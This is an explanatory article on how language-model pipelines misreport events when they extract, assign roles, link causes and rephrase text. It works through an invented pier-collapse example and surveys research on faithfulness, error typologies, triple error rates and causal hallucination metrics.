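# Errors language models introduce when they extract, link and rephrase events from text, and how to measure them

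## What these pipelines do and what it means to be faithful to a source

Event extraction is the task of turning text into structured records of what happened, who took part, and when and where. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) trace the field back to 1991 in *Event Extraction in Large Language Model*, and list financial risk control, tracking patients' illnesses and emergency warning among its uses. Developers once had to write rules or train a model for each kind of event, but now they can often just prompt a general-purpose large language model. Systems that explain events as well as list them commonly use a pipeline, a series of stages that each work on the output of the one before. The final output is a short account of who did what and what caused what, which can read well and still misreport the source document.

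### Four stages and one short passage

An invented news item is short enough to follow all the way through:

> The port authority closed Pier 4 on Monday. Two days later a crane operated by Ostrow Freight collapsed, injuring three dockworkers. The regulator said corrosion may have contributed to the collapse. Shipments were delayed because the dockworkers' union refused to work near the site.

**Extraction** turns the source text, against which the result will be judged, into a list of events. An event is something that happened according to the source, and a verb or a noun usually marks it. The markers here are "closed", "collapsed", "injuring", "corrosion", "delayed" and "refused". "Operated" and "said" are borderline. Leaving them out makes the list tidier but removes the only verbs that connect Ostrow Freight and the regulator to anything else in the text. The collapse also appears twice,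 as a verb and then as a noun, and the pipeline has to recognise that both words refer to the same event. Li and colleagues treat this matching, called event coreference, as a separate task.

**Role assignment** takes the text and the events and adds the actors, meaning the people and organisations that take part. The port authority is the agent of the closure because it acts, and the three dockworkers are the patients of the injury because it happens to them.

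**Causal linking** takes the events with their actors and outputs causal links, directed statements that one event brought about or contributed to another. The passage supports three links: from the collapse to the injuries, from the refusal to the delay and, qualified by "may", from corrosion to the collapse. The output format often cannot record the "may". In *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025), for instance, a narrative consists of exactly two events and a causal connection, which the model must label "causes" or "caused by".

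**Paraphrase** receives the links and actors, sometimes with the source text as well, and writes them up as prose.

Working systems rearrange these steps. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (Das, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for finding recurring storylines in American news about immigration and gun control, using a sample of 2,000 articles on each topic. A parser extracts verb-object pairs as events, and a small classifier trained on labels from Llama 3.3 70B decides which events are causally related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B then writes each linked pair as a sentence. Role assignment comes last, when the same model uses both that sentence and the article to decide who in the sentence is a hero, a threat or a victim. The pipeline produced about 81,000 linked pairs, far too many to check by hand.

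Decostanzi, Corbane and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs*, built a pipeline for humanitarian responders. It uses Llama 3 70B to turn news and field reports about a disaster into a "storyline", a profile with 17 fields such as severity, key drivers and impact on children. The pipeline then converts the storyline into a graph in which every link is labelled either "causes" or "prevents". The last stage retrieves relevant passages from the original documents and writes a cited explanation for each part of the graph. Nine domain experts tried the result and rated the citations 4.33 out of 5 for usefulness and the causal graphs 2.78, the lowest score of any component.

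The same study shows why it matters which text counts as the source. Experts checked 28 causal links against the storyline, which a model had written, rather than against the news and field reports. On average, they found 56% of the links fully supported, 31% partly supported and 9% absent. The paper's conclusion describes the supported links as grounded in source material, but a link can match the storyline and still be wrong if the storyline misstates the reports. The check can therefore miss errors from earlier stages. One expert traced citations back to the original documents, found discrepancies, and gave the system 4 out of 10 for trust, the lowest of the nine scores.

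### What goes wrong in the example

Suppose a pipeline receives the pier passage and returns this:

> The closure of Pier 4 led to the collapse of a crane weakened by corrosion, injuring three dockworkers. Shipping delays then prompted the union to refuse to work near the site.

It is fluent, it stays on topic, and nearly every noun in it comes from the passage. It also contains four kinds of error.

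- **A fabricated link.** The passage puts the closure two days before the collapse and does not otherwise connect them. "Led to" is a causal link that the source neither states nor implies.
- **A reversed link.** The delay and the refusal both happened, but cause and effect have changed places. In the passage the refusal held up the shipments.
- **A lost hedge.** The regulator said that corrosion "may have contributed". The output has corrosion weakening the crane as a plain fact. This is a certainty distortion, a change in how confidently a text expresses a claim.
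- **Three missing actors.** The port authority, Ostrow Freight and the regulator have all gone. A reader can no longer learn who closed the pier, who operated the crane, or whose opinion the remark about corrosion was.

The output also leaves out "Monday". An omission is information that the task requires and the source contains but the output lacks, so leaving out the weekday is an error if the pipeline builds a timeline, but not if it only has to report who did what and why.

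Das and colleagues found real examples of the fabricated link, the reversed link and the missing actor in their own output. One article argued that the law should make education a requirement for immigrants who seek legal status. The pipeline turned this recommendation into a causal claim that requiring education helps young immigrants gain legal status.

### Faithful and true

Output is faithful when the source text supports it, whether or not it is true in the world. If engineers later ruled out corrosion, "The regulator said corrosion may have contributed" would still be a faithful report of the passage. Now suppose the closure did lead to the collapse, because the port authority stopped inspecting cranes on an idle pier. The fabricated link would then be true but still unfaithful, because a reader could not infer it from the passage.

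This kind of error is easy to miss when the result is plausible, as in an example from Das and colleagues. A newspaper described welfare workers who had been ordered to deny food stamps to legal immigrants, and said some of the workers were "fighting their torment" about whether the policy was just. The pipeline attributed the torment to the immigrants. They may well have been in distress, and the rest of the article dwelt on their plight, but the sentence was about the workers.

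Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defend adding information that is missing from the source when it is accurate and improves the summary. In one of their examples, a BBC article about a London mayoral election never mentions the year, but a fine-tuned GPT model correctly added "2016", as did the BBC's own one-sentence summary. However, when annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles by four systems of the time, they found that over 90% of the material the systems had added from outside the articles was wrong. Today's models contain much more factual knowledge, so that figure should not be applied to them. The stronger reasons for requiring faithfulness are practical. An auditor can check whether the passage supports a statement by reading the passage, while checking whether the statement is true may take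 an investigation. Also, someone who reads only the output cannot tell which parts came from the document and which from the model's memory.

### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

Most of the literature calls unfaithful output "hallucination". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides it into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

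By this test the reversed link is intrinsic, because in the passage the refusal caused the shipment delay, while in the output the delay caused the refusal. The fabricated link is extrinsic, because nothing in the passage contradicts the claim that the closure led to the collapse. The lost hedge is harder to classify, but it is also extrinsic, because "may have contributed" doesn't contradict the output's more confident claim, though it doesn't justify that confidence. The missing actors are neither intrinsic nor extrinsic, because the output contains no statement about them to compare with the passage.

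Other papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material that is not there. The fabricated link then becomes intrinsic, because the passage mentions both the closure and the collapse. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, judges extrinsic errors against the model's training data instead of a document. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, keeps the test of contradiction. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how definitions have shifted as models moved from set tasks to open-ended writing. A rate of "intrinsic errors" is therefore hard to interpret unless the definition is given.

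Contradiction is the more useful test for someone auditing a pipeline, because it separates errors by how the auditor proves them. The auditor can prove an intrinsic error by pointing to the sentence that the output contradicts, but proving an extrinsic error means searching the whole source and finding no support for the output. That search covers only four sentences for the pier passage, but it takes much longer for a file of field reports.

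### The FRANK error types

A finer scheme dates from just before large language models took over summarisation. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three crowd workers judge every sentence of 2,250 machine-written news summaries and, where a sentence was wrong, say how. They call their subject "factuality", but they take the article as the truth, so in the terms above they were measuring faithfulness. They found at least one error in 60% of the summaries. The systems are long obsolete (BART was among the best of them) and the rate is now history. The categories have lasted. Here they are with examples made up for the pier passage:

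| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation does not match the source | The port authority repaired Pier 4 on Monday. |
| Entity | A main participant is wrong, or two have swapped places | The regulator closed Pier 4 on Monday. |
| Circumstance | The time, place, manner or modality is wrong | The port authority closed Pier 4 on Friday. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar expression points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | The regulator commented on the collapse. It had closed Pier 4 on Monday. |
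| Discourse link | The connection between statements is wrong, in time or in cause | The union refused to work near the site because shipments were late. |
| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | Ostrow Freight had ignored two safety warnings. |

A seventh type covers sentences too ungrammatical to check. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) later applied the scheme to summaries from ten models, from BART up to GPT-4 Turbo, using Llama 3 70B to assign the labels. Out-of-article and entity errors were common, and coreference errors were rare.

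The scheme classes causal errors as discourse-link errors, a category that also covers errors in the order of events. The fabricated link and the reversed link in the example therefore get the same label, as would a summary that merely put the collapse before the closure. A total count of discourse-link errors does not show whether a pipeline invents causes, reverses them or puts events in the wrong order.

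The category is also hard to apply. It assumes a link between separate statements, and the study found no discourse errors in one of its two datasets because every summary there was a single sentence. The fabricated link in the faulty output is within one sentence and has "led to" as its verb, so an annotator could reasonably call it a predicate error. Classifications of hedges differ too. Pagnoni and colleagues list modality under circumstance, whereas *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), which reuses six of the types to test automatic checkers, counts a lost hedge as a predicate error. In the original study, when all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models also have trouble with the discourse label. Without worked examples, GPT-5 named the error type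 correctly in five of the 30 *InFi-Check* test cases with a reversed causal or temporal connection.

The typology has no category for omissions. The faulty output doesn't say which body closed the pier, but this doesn't count as an entity error because that requires a wrong entity. Pagnoni and colleagues call their typology complete because annotators put only about 1% of errors under "other", but the annotators judged only the sentences that the summaries contained, so they would have found no errors in an empty summary.

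Catching an omission requires a list, made beforehand, of what the output should contain. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists to evaluate summaries of novels. GPT-4o lists the key facts in each stretch of a book, and each summary is then scored separately on recall, the share of the listed facts that it reproduces, and faithfulness, the share of its sentences that the book supports. For the pier passage, the list would have to include the port authority, Ostrow Freight and the regulator, and a person would first have to decide that the task required all three.

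## Extracting events and assigning roles

Extraction and role assignment usually produce one record for each event. The record for the first sentence of the pier passage would have "closed" as the event word, closure as the event type, the port authority as the agent, Pier 4 as the place, and Monday as the time. A model often fills in the whole record in one response, but it still has to decide which word marks an event, what type of event it is, who or what goes in each slot, and which mentions refer to the same actor. It can get any of these decisions wrong separately, and an early mistake often forces a later one.

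### Four decisions

An extractor can miss an event word, especially a noun such as "corrosion". It can also record an event that never happened. The passage ends with the union refusing "to work near the site". Because "work" is a verb with a clear agent, an extractor can wrongly record that the union worked near the site. Refusals, denials, plans and threats all carry this risk because they name an event without asserting that it took place.

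Next, the model assigns the event a type. In business news "collapsed" usually means that a company failed, and a pipeline built to track financial risk may have a type for business failure but none for structural failure. Given "a crane operated by Ostrow Freight collapsed", the model may choose business failure and fill the slot for the failed company with Ostrow Freight, the only company in the sentence. The resulting record is well-formed, but it describes a business failure that the text doesn't mention.

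When the text has no answer for a slot, a model may fill it from background knowledge. The passage never names the regulator, but a model trained on a lot of American news may enter the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The passage also doesn't say where the crane stood. Pier 4 is the only named place, so a model may guess that the collapse happened there, and a human reader could make the same guess without noticing. But "Wednesday" is a sound entry for the date of the collapse, even though the passage never uses the word, because it follows from Monday plus two days.

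The last step is merging mentions of the same actor. The passage mentions three dockworkers and a dockworkers' union. If the pipeline treats them as one actor, it records either that the injured dockworkers refused to work or that the whole union was injured. If it merges the port authority with the regulator, it records that the regulator closed the pier. A wrong merge does more damage than a wrong slot because it alters every record that mentions either actor. A missed merge does less damage than a wrong one, but it splits one actor's history between two entries, so a search for either finds only part of it.

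*Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE-KG, a pipeline that restricts how a language model merges mentions. The model receives a small cluster of similar mentions and can only propose actions from a short list, such as merging entries or keeping one unchanged. Ordinary code then checks that the entries exist and that the request has the right form, carries it out and logs it. The code can't verify that two mentions refer to the same thing, but an auditor can read the log. The log may be long. In three related technical standards, the pipeline reduced 638 mentions to 285 entities, merging more than half of the mentions into other entries.

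### Swapped agents and patients

The pier passage needs an extra sentence to illustrate a plausible swap of agent and patient, because none of its events has one organisation acting on another. Suppose the item continued, "Ostrow Freight was sued by the port authority." An extractor that takes the first name as the agent will record that Ostrow Freight sued the port authority. Both names and the verb come from the source, and the false version is about as plausible as the true one. Most of the original passage is safer because a swap there produces nonsense, such as a pier closing a port authority.

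In the best-known public case of a wrong role, Apple's iPhone software, which used a language model to condense groups of notifications, summarised a BBC News alert in December 2024 as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson. The summary had a real event and a real participant, but it put Mangione in the patient slot, where Thompson belonged. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of iOS 18.3, and italicised the rest to distinguish them from the apps' own text. Later that year it restored news summaries with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning. The case is now historical and involved a small model running on a phone, but it shows one advantage of a pipeline with separate stages.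 If the software had stored a record of who shot whom, an auditor could have seen whether the error arose in extracting the event or in rephrasing it.

Some research suggests that models trained only to predict words give roles less weight than people do. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* using reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly be the agent. They paired each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that kept the meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that swapped the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). They then ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B and measured how similar the patterns of activity inside each model were.

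In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the version with the roles swapped than to the passive version, so grammatical form affected similarity more than who saved whom. Students who rated the similarity of the same kinds of pairs judged the passive version to be closer.

Roles might still be encoded in some small part of the pattern, so the researchers looked for them there in a second experiment, using 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in twelve grammatical structures. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' activity whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, and tested it on structures it had not seen. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier did much better with BERT's attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws on every other word. It reached 79% accuracy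 using a single head, in which verbs gave more weight to the agent than to the patient across most of the structures. For comparison, about 70% of the students rated the pairs with matching roles as more similar. The researchers tested heads only in BERT, because their method needs a model in which words can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

These results don't show that a model will answer wrongly when asked who sued whom, because Denning and colleagues never asked the models a question. They mostly looked at one pattern per sentence, while a model producing an answer can use its attention heads to go back to the individual words. A similarity score shows which information dominates a pattern, but other information can still be present and usable. The four models are also old or small and had no training beyond word prediction, unlike the models in current pipelines.

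In ordinary news, a model can get most roles right from plausibility alone. For example, it can guess that a crane injured a dockworker rather than the reverse. High accuracy on such text is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on reversible sentences, where either participant could plausibly be the agent and a swap would go unnoticed. A test set should include reversible sentences in both active and passive form, with each pair of names in both orders. The model should record the same agent for the active and passive versions of an event, and a different agent when swapping the names changes who did what.

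### Choosing an event type from a codebook

Political scientists have coded events by hand for decades, using codebooks that define each category and give rules for borderline cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies how well language models apply one. Each test item was a news passage with the source (the actor who does something) and the target (the actor it is directed at) already marked. The model only had to choose one of 15 categories, such as AID, THREATEN or PROTEST.

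Assigning the right event code is harder than it sounds, because the code depends on whether an action has happened. Three reports can all contain the words "hunger strike" and need different codes. If a dissident announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the correct code is THREATEN. If the strike takes place, it is PROTEST, and if the dissident ends it after negotiations, it is YIELD.

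The study tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1). It scored them by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results across categories, with 1 as a perfect score. Given only the names of the 15 categories, the models averaged 0.457 on 1,033 items. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and a fuller codebook with examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633. The added guidance helped mainly with fine distinctions. When the models only had to judge whether an action was cooperative or hostile, they scored 0.893 from the names alone, and the full codebook added 0.021. An older system built specifically for this codebook scored higher than the models on the 15 categories, at 0.824. It turns the definitions into statements, tests whether the text entails them, and then uses a decision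 tree to decide whether the action has happened.

The researchers then changed the codebook in ways that should not have affected the answers. When they reversed the order of the entries in the full version, 21.2% of the answers on a subset of 312 items changed. Accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, so anyone looking only at the overall score would have missed that about a fifth of the answers depended on the order of the entries.

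In another test, He and colleagues shuffled the names among the definitions, so that, for example, the definition of a threat had the name AID. A model following the definitions should answer AID when North Korea threatens to shell something. With the full codebook, the models scored only 0.081. He and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this test. They renamed the entries but didn't change the rest of the prompt, so the instructions still used the old names, including in a rule that a protest making a request counts as PROTEST. Because the models had contradictory instructions, we can't tell from the low score whether they ignored the definitions and went by the familiar meanings of the names.

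A further, more informative test replaced the names with neutral labels such as LABEL_1. The models scored 0.519 with the full codebook, 0.566 with the short definitions, and 0.152 with worked examples but no full definitions. Some old names remained in these prompts too, but a gap that large suggests that the models use definitions, though imperfectly.

The study does not measure role assignment, because it supplied both actors. In a full pipeline, an earlier step must identify them. If that step swaps them, the record will show the security forces protesting against the dissident, even if the event category is correct. He and colleagues list a test with source and target reversed as future work.

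### How often extracted triples are wrong

Many pipelines store what they extract as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (port authority, closed, Pier 4), and join these into a knowledge graph. Published error rates for triples vary widely.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a low error rate for a research agent the team built to search the web and write reports. The researchers examined 6,014 triples from the first round of extraction in 100 research tasks and classed 2.4% as anomalous. In 1.48% of all triples, the evidence was relevant to the relation but did not directly state it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the relation's meaning or direction. One of these distorted triples had media misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people worsening the legal barriers facing transgender people, and the system later changed the relation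 to "results from".

*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports far worse results. Qwen3-32B, an open model, extracted triples from medical papers on diabetes and later judged that the text supported only 40.2% of them. Some of the errors were reversals, such as recording that a stroke caused an embolism when the embolism had caused the stroke. The paper calls these reversals "systematic" but gives no rate for them, so they can't be compared with the 0.27% that Shi and colleagues found.

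In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) ran a compressed version of Gemma 4 on a single consumer graphics card. The model reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.67 on 500 relations from a hand-labelled collection, which puts it between the previous two results.

| Study | Extracting model | Relations allowed | What the result was compared with | Share judged right |
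|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 | Any wording | Evidence that a model had selected and summarised from web pages | 97.6% |
| Belova and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 28 medical relations | Passages from medical papers | 40.2% |
| Belova and colleagues | Grok 4 Fast | 28 medical relations | Passages from medical papers | 79.4% |
| Jourlin | Gemma 4 | 96 general relations | Human labels, with lenient matching | 74% |

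Part of the spread comes from the model. With the same relations and the same judge, Qwen3-32B and Grok 4 Fast produced results 39 points apart.

The schema, the set of types and relations that a record may use, probably matters as well. The agent in Shi and colleagues could describe relations in the evidence's own words and was prompted for only the most important ones. The medical extractor had to choose from 28 relations with technical meanings. One of them, "has finding site", names the part of the body where a condition occurs, but Qwen3-32B used it to record that diabetes has the finding site "urban area". It also linked obesity to diabetes by seven different relations, none of which the researchers considered valid. The list included pairs that differ only in direction, such as "finding site of" and "has finding site", so choosing the wrong one reverses the triple even when the model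 has interpreted the text correctly.

Measured error rates also depend on what counts as an error. The judge in Belova and colleagues had to reject a triple if the text didn't support it, if the relation didn't suit the two terms, or if the triple added nothing of medical value. A faithful but trivial triple would count as an error. In a separate check of whether relations were used properly, the same judge approved only 53.4% of triples taken from UMLS, a medical vocabulary maintained by experts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 82.5%. Because the first judge rejected nearly half of these expert-maintained triples, much of the error it finds elsewhere may be due to its own strictness.

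Support scores also depend on how missing verdicts are counted. When Gemini judged whether Grok's triples were supported, it accepted 73.3%, rejected 8.0% and gave no clear verdict on the rest. Leaving out the undecided triples would raise Grok's score to 90%.

The 2.4% figure also has weaknesses. The analysis does not identify the judge or which of the two models did the extracting. Like the experts' check of the disaster storylines, it compared the output with text prepared by a model instead of the original documents, and it did not account for omissions. Both research groups also had a stake in their figures, because Shi and colleagues were defending their own system and Belova and colleagues wanted to beat Qwen3-32B, their baseline.

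Lenient matching can hide the errors being measured. Jourlin built groups of synonyms from the model's own confusions, then counted an answer as correct if it was in the same group as the human label. One group includes both "located in" and "contains", so a triple placing a country inside one of its cities could pass. Another group includes "spouse", "mother" and "father".

Automatic sorting of errors can similarly miss a triple whose subject and object are swapped. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) turns each triple into a sentence, compares it with sentences made from a reference graph, and removes the pairs that are similar enough. It sorts the rest into wrong relations, wrong entities, extra triples and missing ones. But "The port authority sued Ostrow Freight" and "Ostrow Freight sued the port authority" contain the same words, and Denning and colleagues found that models represent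 such pairs as very similar. The sorting method uses a different kind of model, made for comparing sentences, so the problem may be smaller there. Still, a swapped triple could pass as a match and never be sorted. Comparing subject with subject and object with object first would avoid this.

I would not assume that any of these rates hold for another pipeline. The strongest extractor among those tested may be GPT-5, from August 2025, so newer models may well do better. The rates will still depend on the choice of schema and the definition of an error.

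### Designing the record

A builder has to decide whether to fix the schema in advance. A fixed schema makes records easy to count and compare, but it forces every event into one of its types, so a crane collapse can be recorded as a business failure. Free wording lets the record follow the text, but "sued", "took to court" and "filed a claim against" become three relations, and a search for one misses the others. The pipeline built by Abolhasani and colleagues keeps the original wording of each relation and adds a standard label afterwards, based on which relations resemble each other. Even with a fixed schema, it is worth storing the source's own verb next to the type, so that an auditor who sees "business failure" beside "a crane collapsed" can recognize the error without further investigation. The schema should also have only one direction for each relation, with slots named for what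 the actors do, such as "who sued" and "who was sued".

Every slot should accept "not stated" as an answer. Jourlin forbade the model to answer "none" or "unknown". That does little harm on a test made of relations that human annotators have already found, but in a working pipeline many pairs of actors have no relation, and a model forced to answer will invent one. TRACE-KG attaches eight optional details to each relation, including time, place and uncertainty, and stores an explicit empty value when the text gives none. In the pier passage, the location of the crane and the name of the regulator should both be "not stated". A model can also answer "not stated" when the information is in the text, so a builder should check a sample of the empty slots as well as the full ones.

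Finally, each filled slot should come with the source text that supports it. TRACE-KG stores a supporting excerpt for every entity and relation. A simple text search can confirm that a quotation occurs in the document, which catches invented ones with very little computation, but it can't confirm that the quotation supports the entry. If the record gives Pier 4 as the place of the collapse and quotes "closed Pier 4 on Monday", the search succeeds even though the entry is unsupported. A person can easily see the problem when the quotation is attached to the location, but could miss it if the whole record had only one quotation, such as "a crane operated by Ostrow Freight collapsed, injuring three dockworkers", which supports everything except the location. For a merged actor, the record should list every mention that the pipeline combined, so that "three dockworkers" and "the dockworkers'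 union" appear side by side.

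## Causal links the source does not state

After a pipeline extracts events and actors, it identifies which events caused which. The basic task, event causality identification, is to determine whether a text presents one of two events as causing the other. Doing this for every pair of events gives a causal graph of the whole document. The pier passage has six events and therefore 15 pairs, and the text does not causally link most of them.

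### Stated, implied and merely plausible links

The passage states all three links counted so far. Grammar ties "injuring" to the collapse, "because" joins the delay to the refusal, and "may have contributed to" joins the corrosion to the collapse. The passage arguably implies a fourth link. It doesn't explain why the union refused to work near the site, but most readers will assume the collapse was the reason. Other links are merely plausible. For example, closing a pier could delay shipments, but the passage gives a different reason for the delay.

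The source neither states nor implies that the closure caused the collapse, so that link is fabricated. "Two days later" gives only the order of the two events, which isn't evidence of a cause.

A rough way to sort causal links is to add a denial of each one to the text. "The refusal had nothing to do with the delay" contradicts the passage, so that link is stated. "The collapse had nothing to do with the refusal" doesn't contradict the passage but would surprise most readers, which suggests the link is implied. "The closure had nothing to do with the collapse" would neither contradict the passage nor surprise most readers. If a link is hedged, the denial has to target the hedged claim, which here is the regulator's remark that corrosion may have played a part.

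Researchers differ on what counts as a causal link. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), counts both stated and implied relations if a reader can identify them from the text alone. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation*, by Zeng, Hu and colleagues (2025), requires a cause to be a precondition of its effect and to make that effect inevitable. Corrosion that "may have contributed" to a collapse does not meet the second definition, and neither would many of the causes reported in newspapers.

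A text can also state a causal link that is false. García Corral, Béchara and colleagues, in *Causally fooled in the name of being honest?*, give the example of a sentence arguing that climate change isn't real because cold snaps are increasing. An extractor should record that claim as stated. Gemma 7B failed on a similar sentence, about a traveller who couldn't land in Tokyo because Godzilla had taken over the runway. It answered that the sentence was not causal because Godzilla does not exist.

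### Causal hallucination

Causal hallucination is a model's tendency to call pairs of events causal whether or not they are. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, reported it as a serious problem in ChatGPT. To measure it, Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, proposed the Causal Hallucination Rate:

> Causal Hallucination Rate = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

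This score is a model's accuracy on causal pairs minus its accuracy on non-causal pairs, in percentage points. Despite the name, it is not the share of links that the model invents. A model that always answers "causal" gets every causal pair right and every other pair wrong, so it scores 100. A negative score means that the model leans towards "not causal". Zero means only that the two accuracies are equal, which coin-flipping would also achieve, so the score needs to be read alongside the mean of the two accuracies.

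In the last two columns below, accuracy on causal pairs is calculated as the mean plus half the gap, and accuracy on the rest as the mean minus half the gap. The test pairs are from EventStoryLine, a collection of news articles with hand-labelled causal links, and both events in each pair are in the same sentence.

| Model | Causal Hallucination Rate | Mean accuracy | Causal pairs called causal | Non-causal pairs called causal |
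|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.54 | 52.97% | 95% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with the Dr.ECI prompting method | 100.00 | 50.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on reasoning | 6.26 | 66.00% | 69% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.59 | 58.97% | 89% | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.27 | 58.76% | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 53.30 | 51.40% | 78% | 75% |

GPT-4 scores better than the untrained small model on the new measure but barely distinguishes the two kinds of pair. Dr.ECI splits the decision into steps and gives them to several copies of a model with different roles. It called every pair causal when run with a model this small.

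Zhao and Yan trained the fine-tuned version on written explanations. They had Llama 3.1 8B explain its answers for labelled pairs, kept the explanations that reached the right answer, and had the small model reword them to be closer to its usual output. Training on yes-or-no labels alone reduced the rate only to 66.67, so the explanations seem to matter. In one test sentence, a lawyer argues that a client should be allowed to stay in a clinic until a judge approves her placement. Before training, the model answered that the argument caused the approval. After training, it correctly answered that the approval was a separate future event.

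By the same arithmetic, the improvement also reduced the share of causal pairs the model recognised from 95% to 69%, and the model still labelled more than a third of the non-causal pairs as causal.

### When almost no pair is causal

Even a fairly accurate model will produce mostly fabricated links if few pairs are causal. In the version of Causal-TimeBank that Zhao and Yan used, another collection of labelled news, only 298 of 7,656 pairs are causal, or 3.9%. Suppose a model finds 90% of the causal pairs and wrongly accepts 10% of the others:

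> True links found: 0.90 × 298 ≈ 268
>
> False links added: 0.10 × 7,358 ≈ 736
>
> Precision: 268 ÷ (268 + 736) ≈ 27%

On Causal-TimeBank, nearly three of every four links the model outputs are false, although it classifies 90% of causal pairs and 90% of non-causal pairs correctly and its Causal Hallucination Rate is zero. Its precision would be 90% on a test set with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. To reach that precision on Causal-TimeBank with the same recall, it could wrongly accept only about 30 of the 7,358 non-causal pairs, or 0.4%.

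Real models do much worse than this imaginary one. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate on Causal-TimeBank from 84.55 to 11.37, but its precision, calculated from the published accuracies, rose only from about 4% to about 7%. *SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models from 2024 with a plain prompt. GPT-4o-mini found 80.5% of the causal pairs with a precision of 5.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro found 95.6% with a precision of 4.7%.

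The choice of test pairs can hide these errors. Hao and colleagues' method reached a precision of 13.8% on Causal-TimeBank with GPT-4o-mini. When they tested it under an earlier study's rules, which cut long texts down to the sentences containing the two events and paired events at random to make the non-causal examples, precision was 84.3%. An auditor who sees such a figure should ask what share of the test pairs was causal and where the non-causal ones came from.

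Some of the "false" links may be sound. Zeng and colleagues describe Causal-TimeBank as focusing mainly on explicit causal links. If its annotators passed over implied links, a model that correctly inferred that the collapse led to the union's refusal would be marked wrong, which would lower its precision. Only rechecking the rejected links by hand would show how much of the gap this explains, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason for a precision near 5%.

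Longer documents make the problem harder because the number of event pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of events. Six events make 15 pairs and 40 make 780, but a news report with 40 events is unlikely to describe hundreds of causal links. Asking a model to list the causal links instead of testing each pair saves computation, but the model still has to choose from all 780 pairs.

### Larger models and longer texts

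Not every model tends to add causal links. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality*, built a test from EventStoryLine in which half of the event pairs are causal and the two events can be in different sentences. They varied the length of the text but kept the number of events between 20 and 40. The figures below are again accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on non-causal pairs, so a positive figure means the model finds too many links and a negative figure means it finds too few.

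| Model | Under 300 words | 300 to 600 words | 600 to 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.2 | +20.3 | +46.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −41.5 | −5.7 | +8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.0 | +8.0 | +29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −49.3 | −23.2 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | +35.6 | +41.8 | +44.7 |

Zhao, Li and colleagues call the opposite error causal neglect. Qwen2.5-14B often replied that the context was too limited to decide, then answered "not causal" where human readers could see a link. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, over-linked, scoring +29.5 on the shortest texts. The version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on R1's output also over-linked, which suggests that one model can pick up the bias from another.

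Every model in the table shifts towards adding links as the texts get longer. When the researchers held length at 600 to 1,000 words and raised the number of events, every model shifted away from adding links. Both patterns would make sense if models link events more readily when there are few other events nearby. That is a guess from the numbers, but it gives builders a reason to measure long reports with few events separately from short reports with many.

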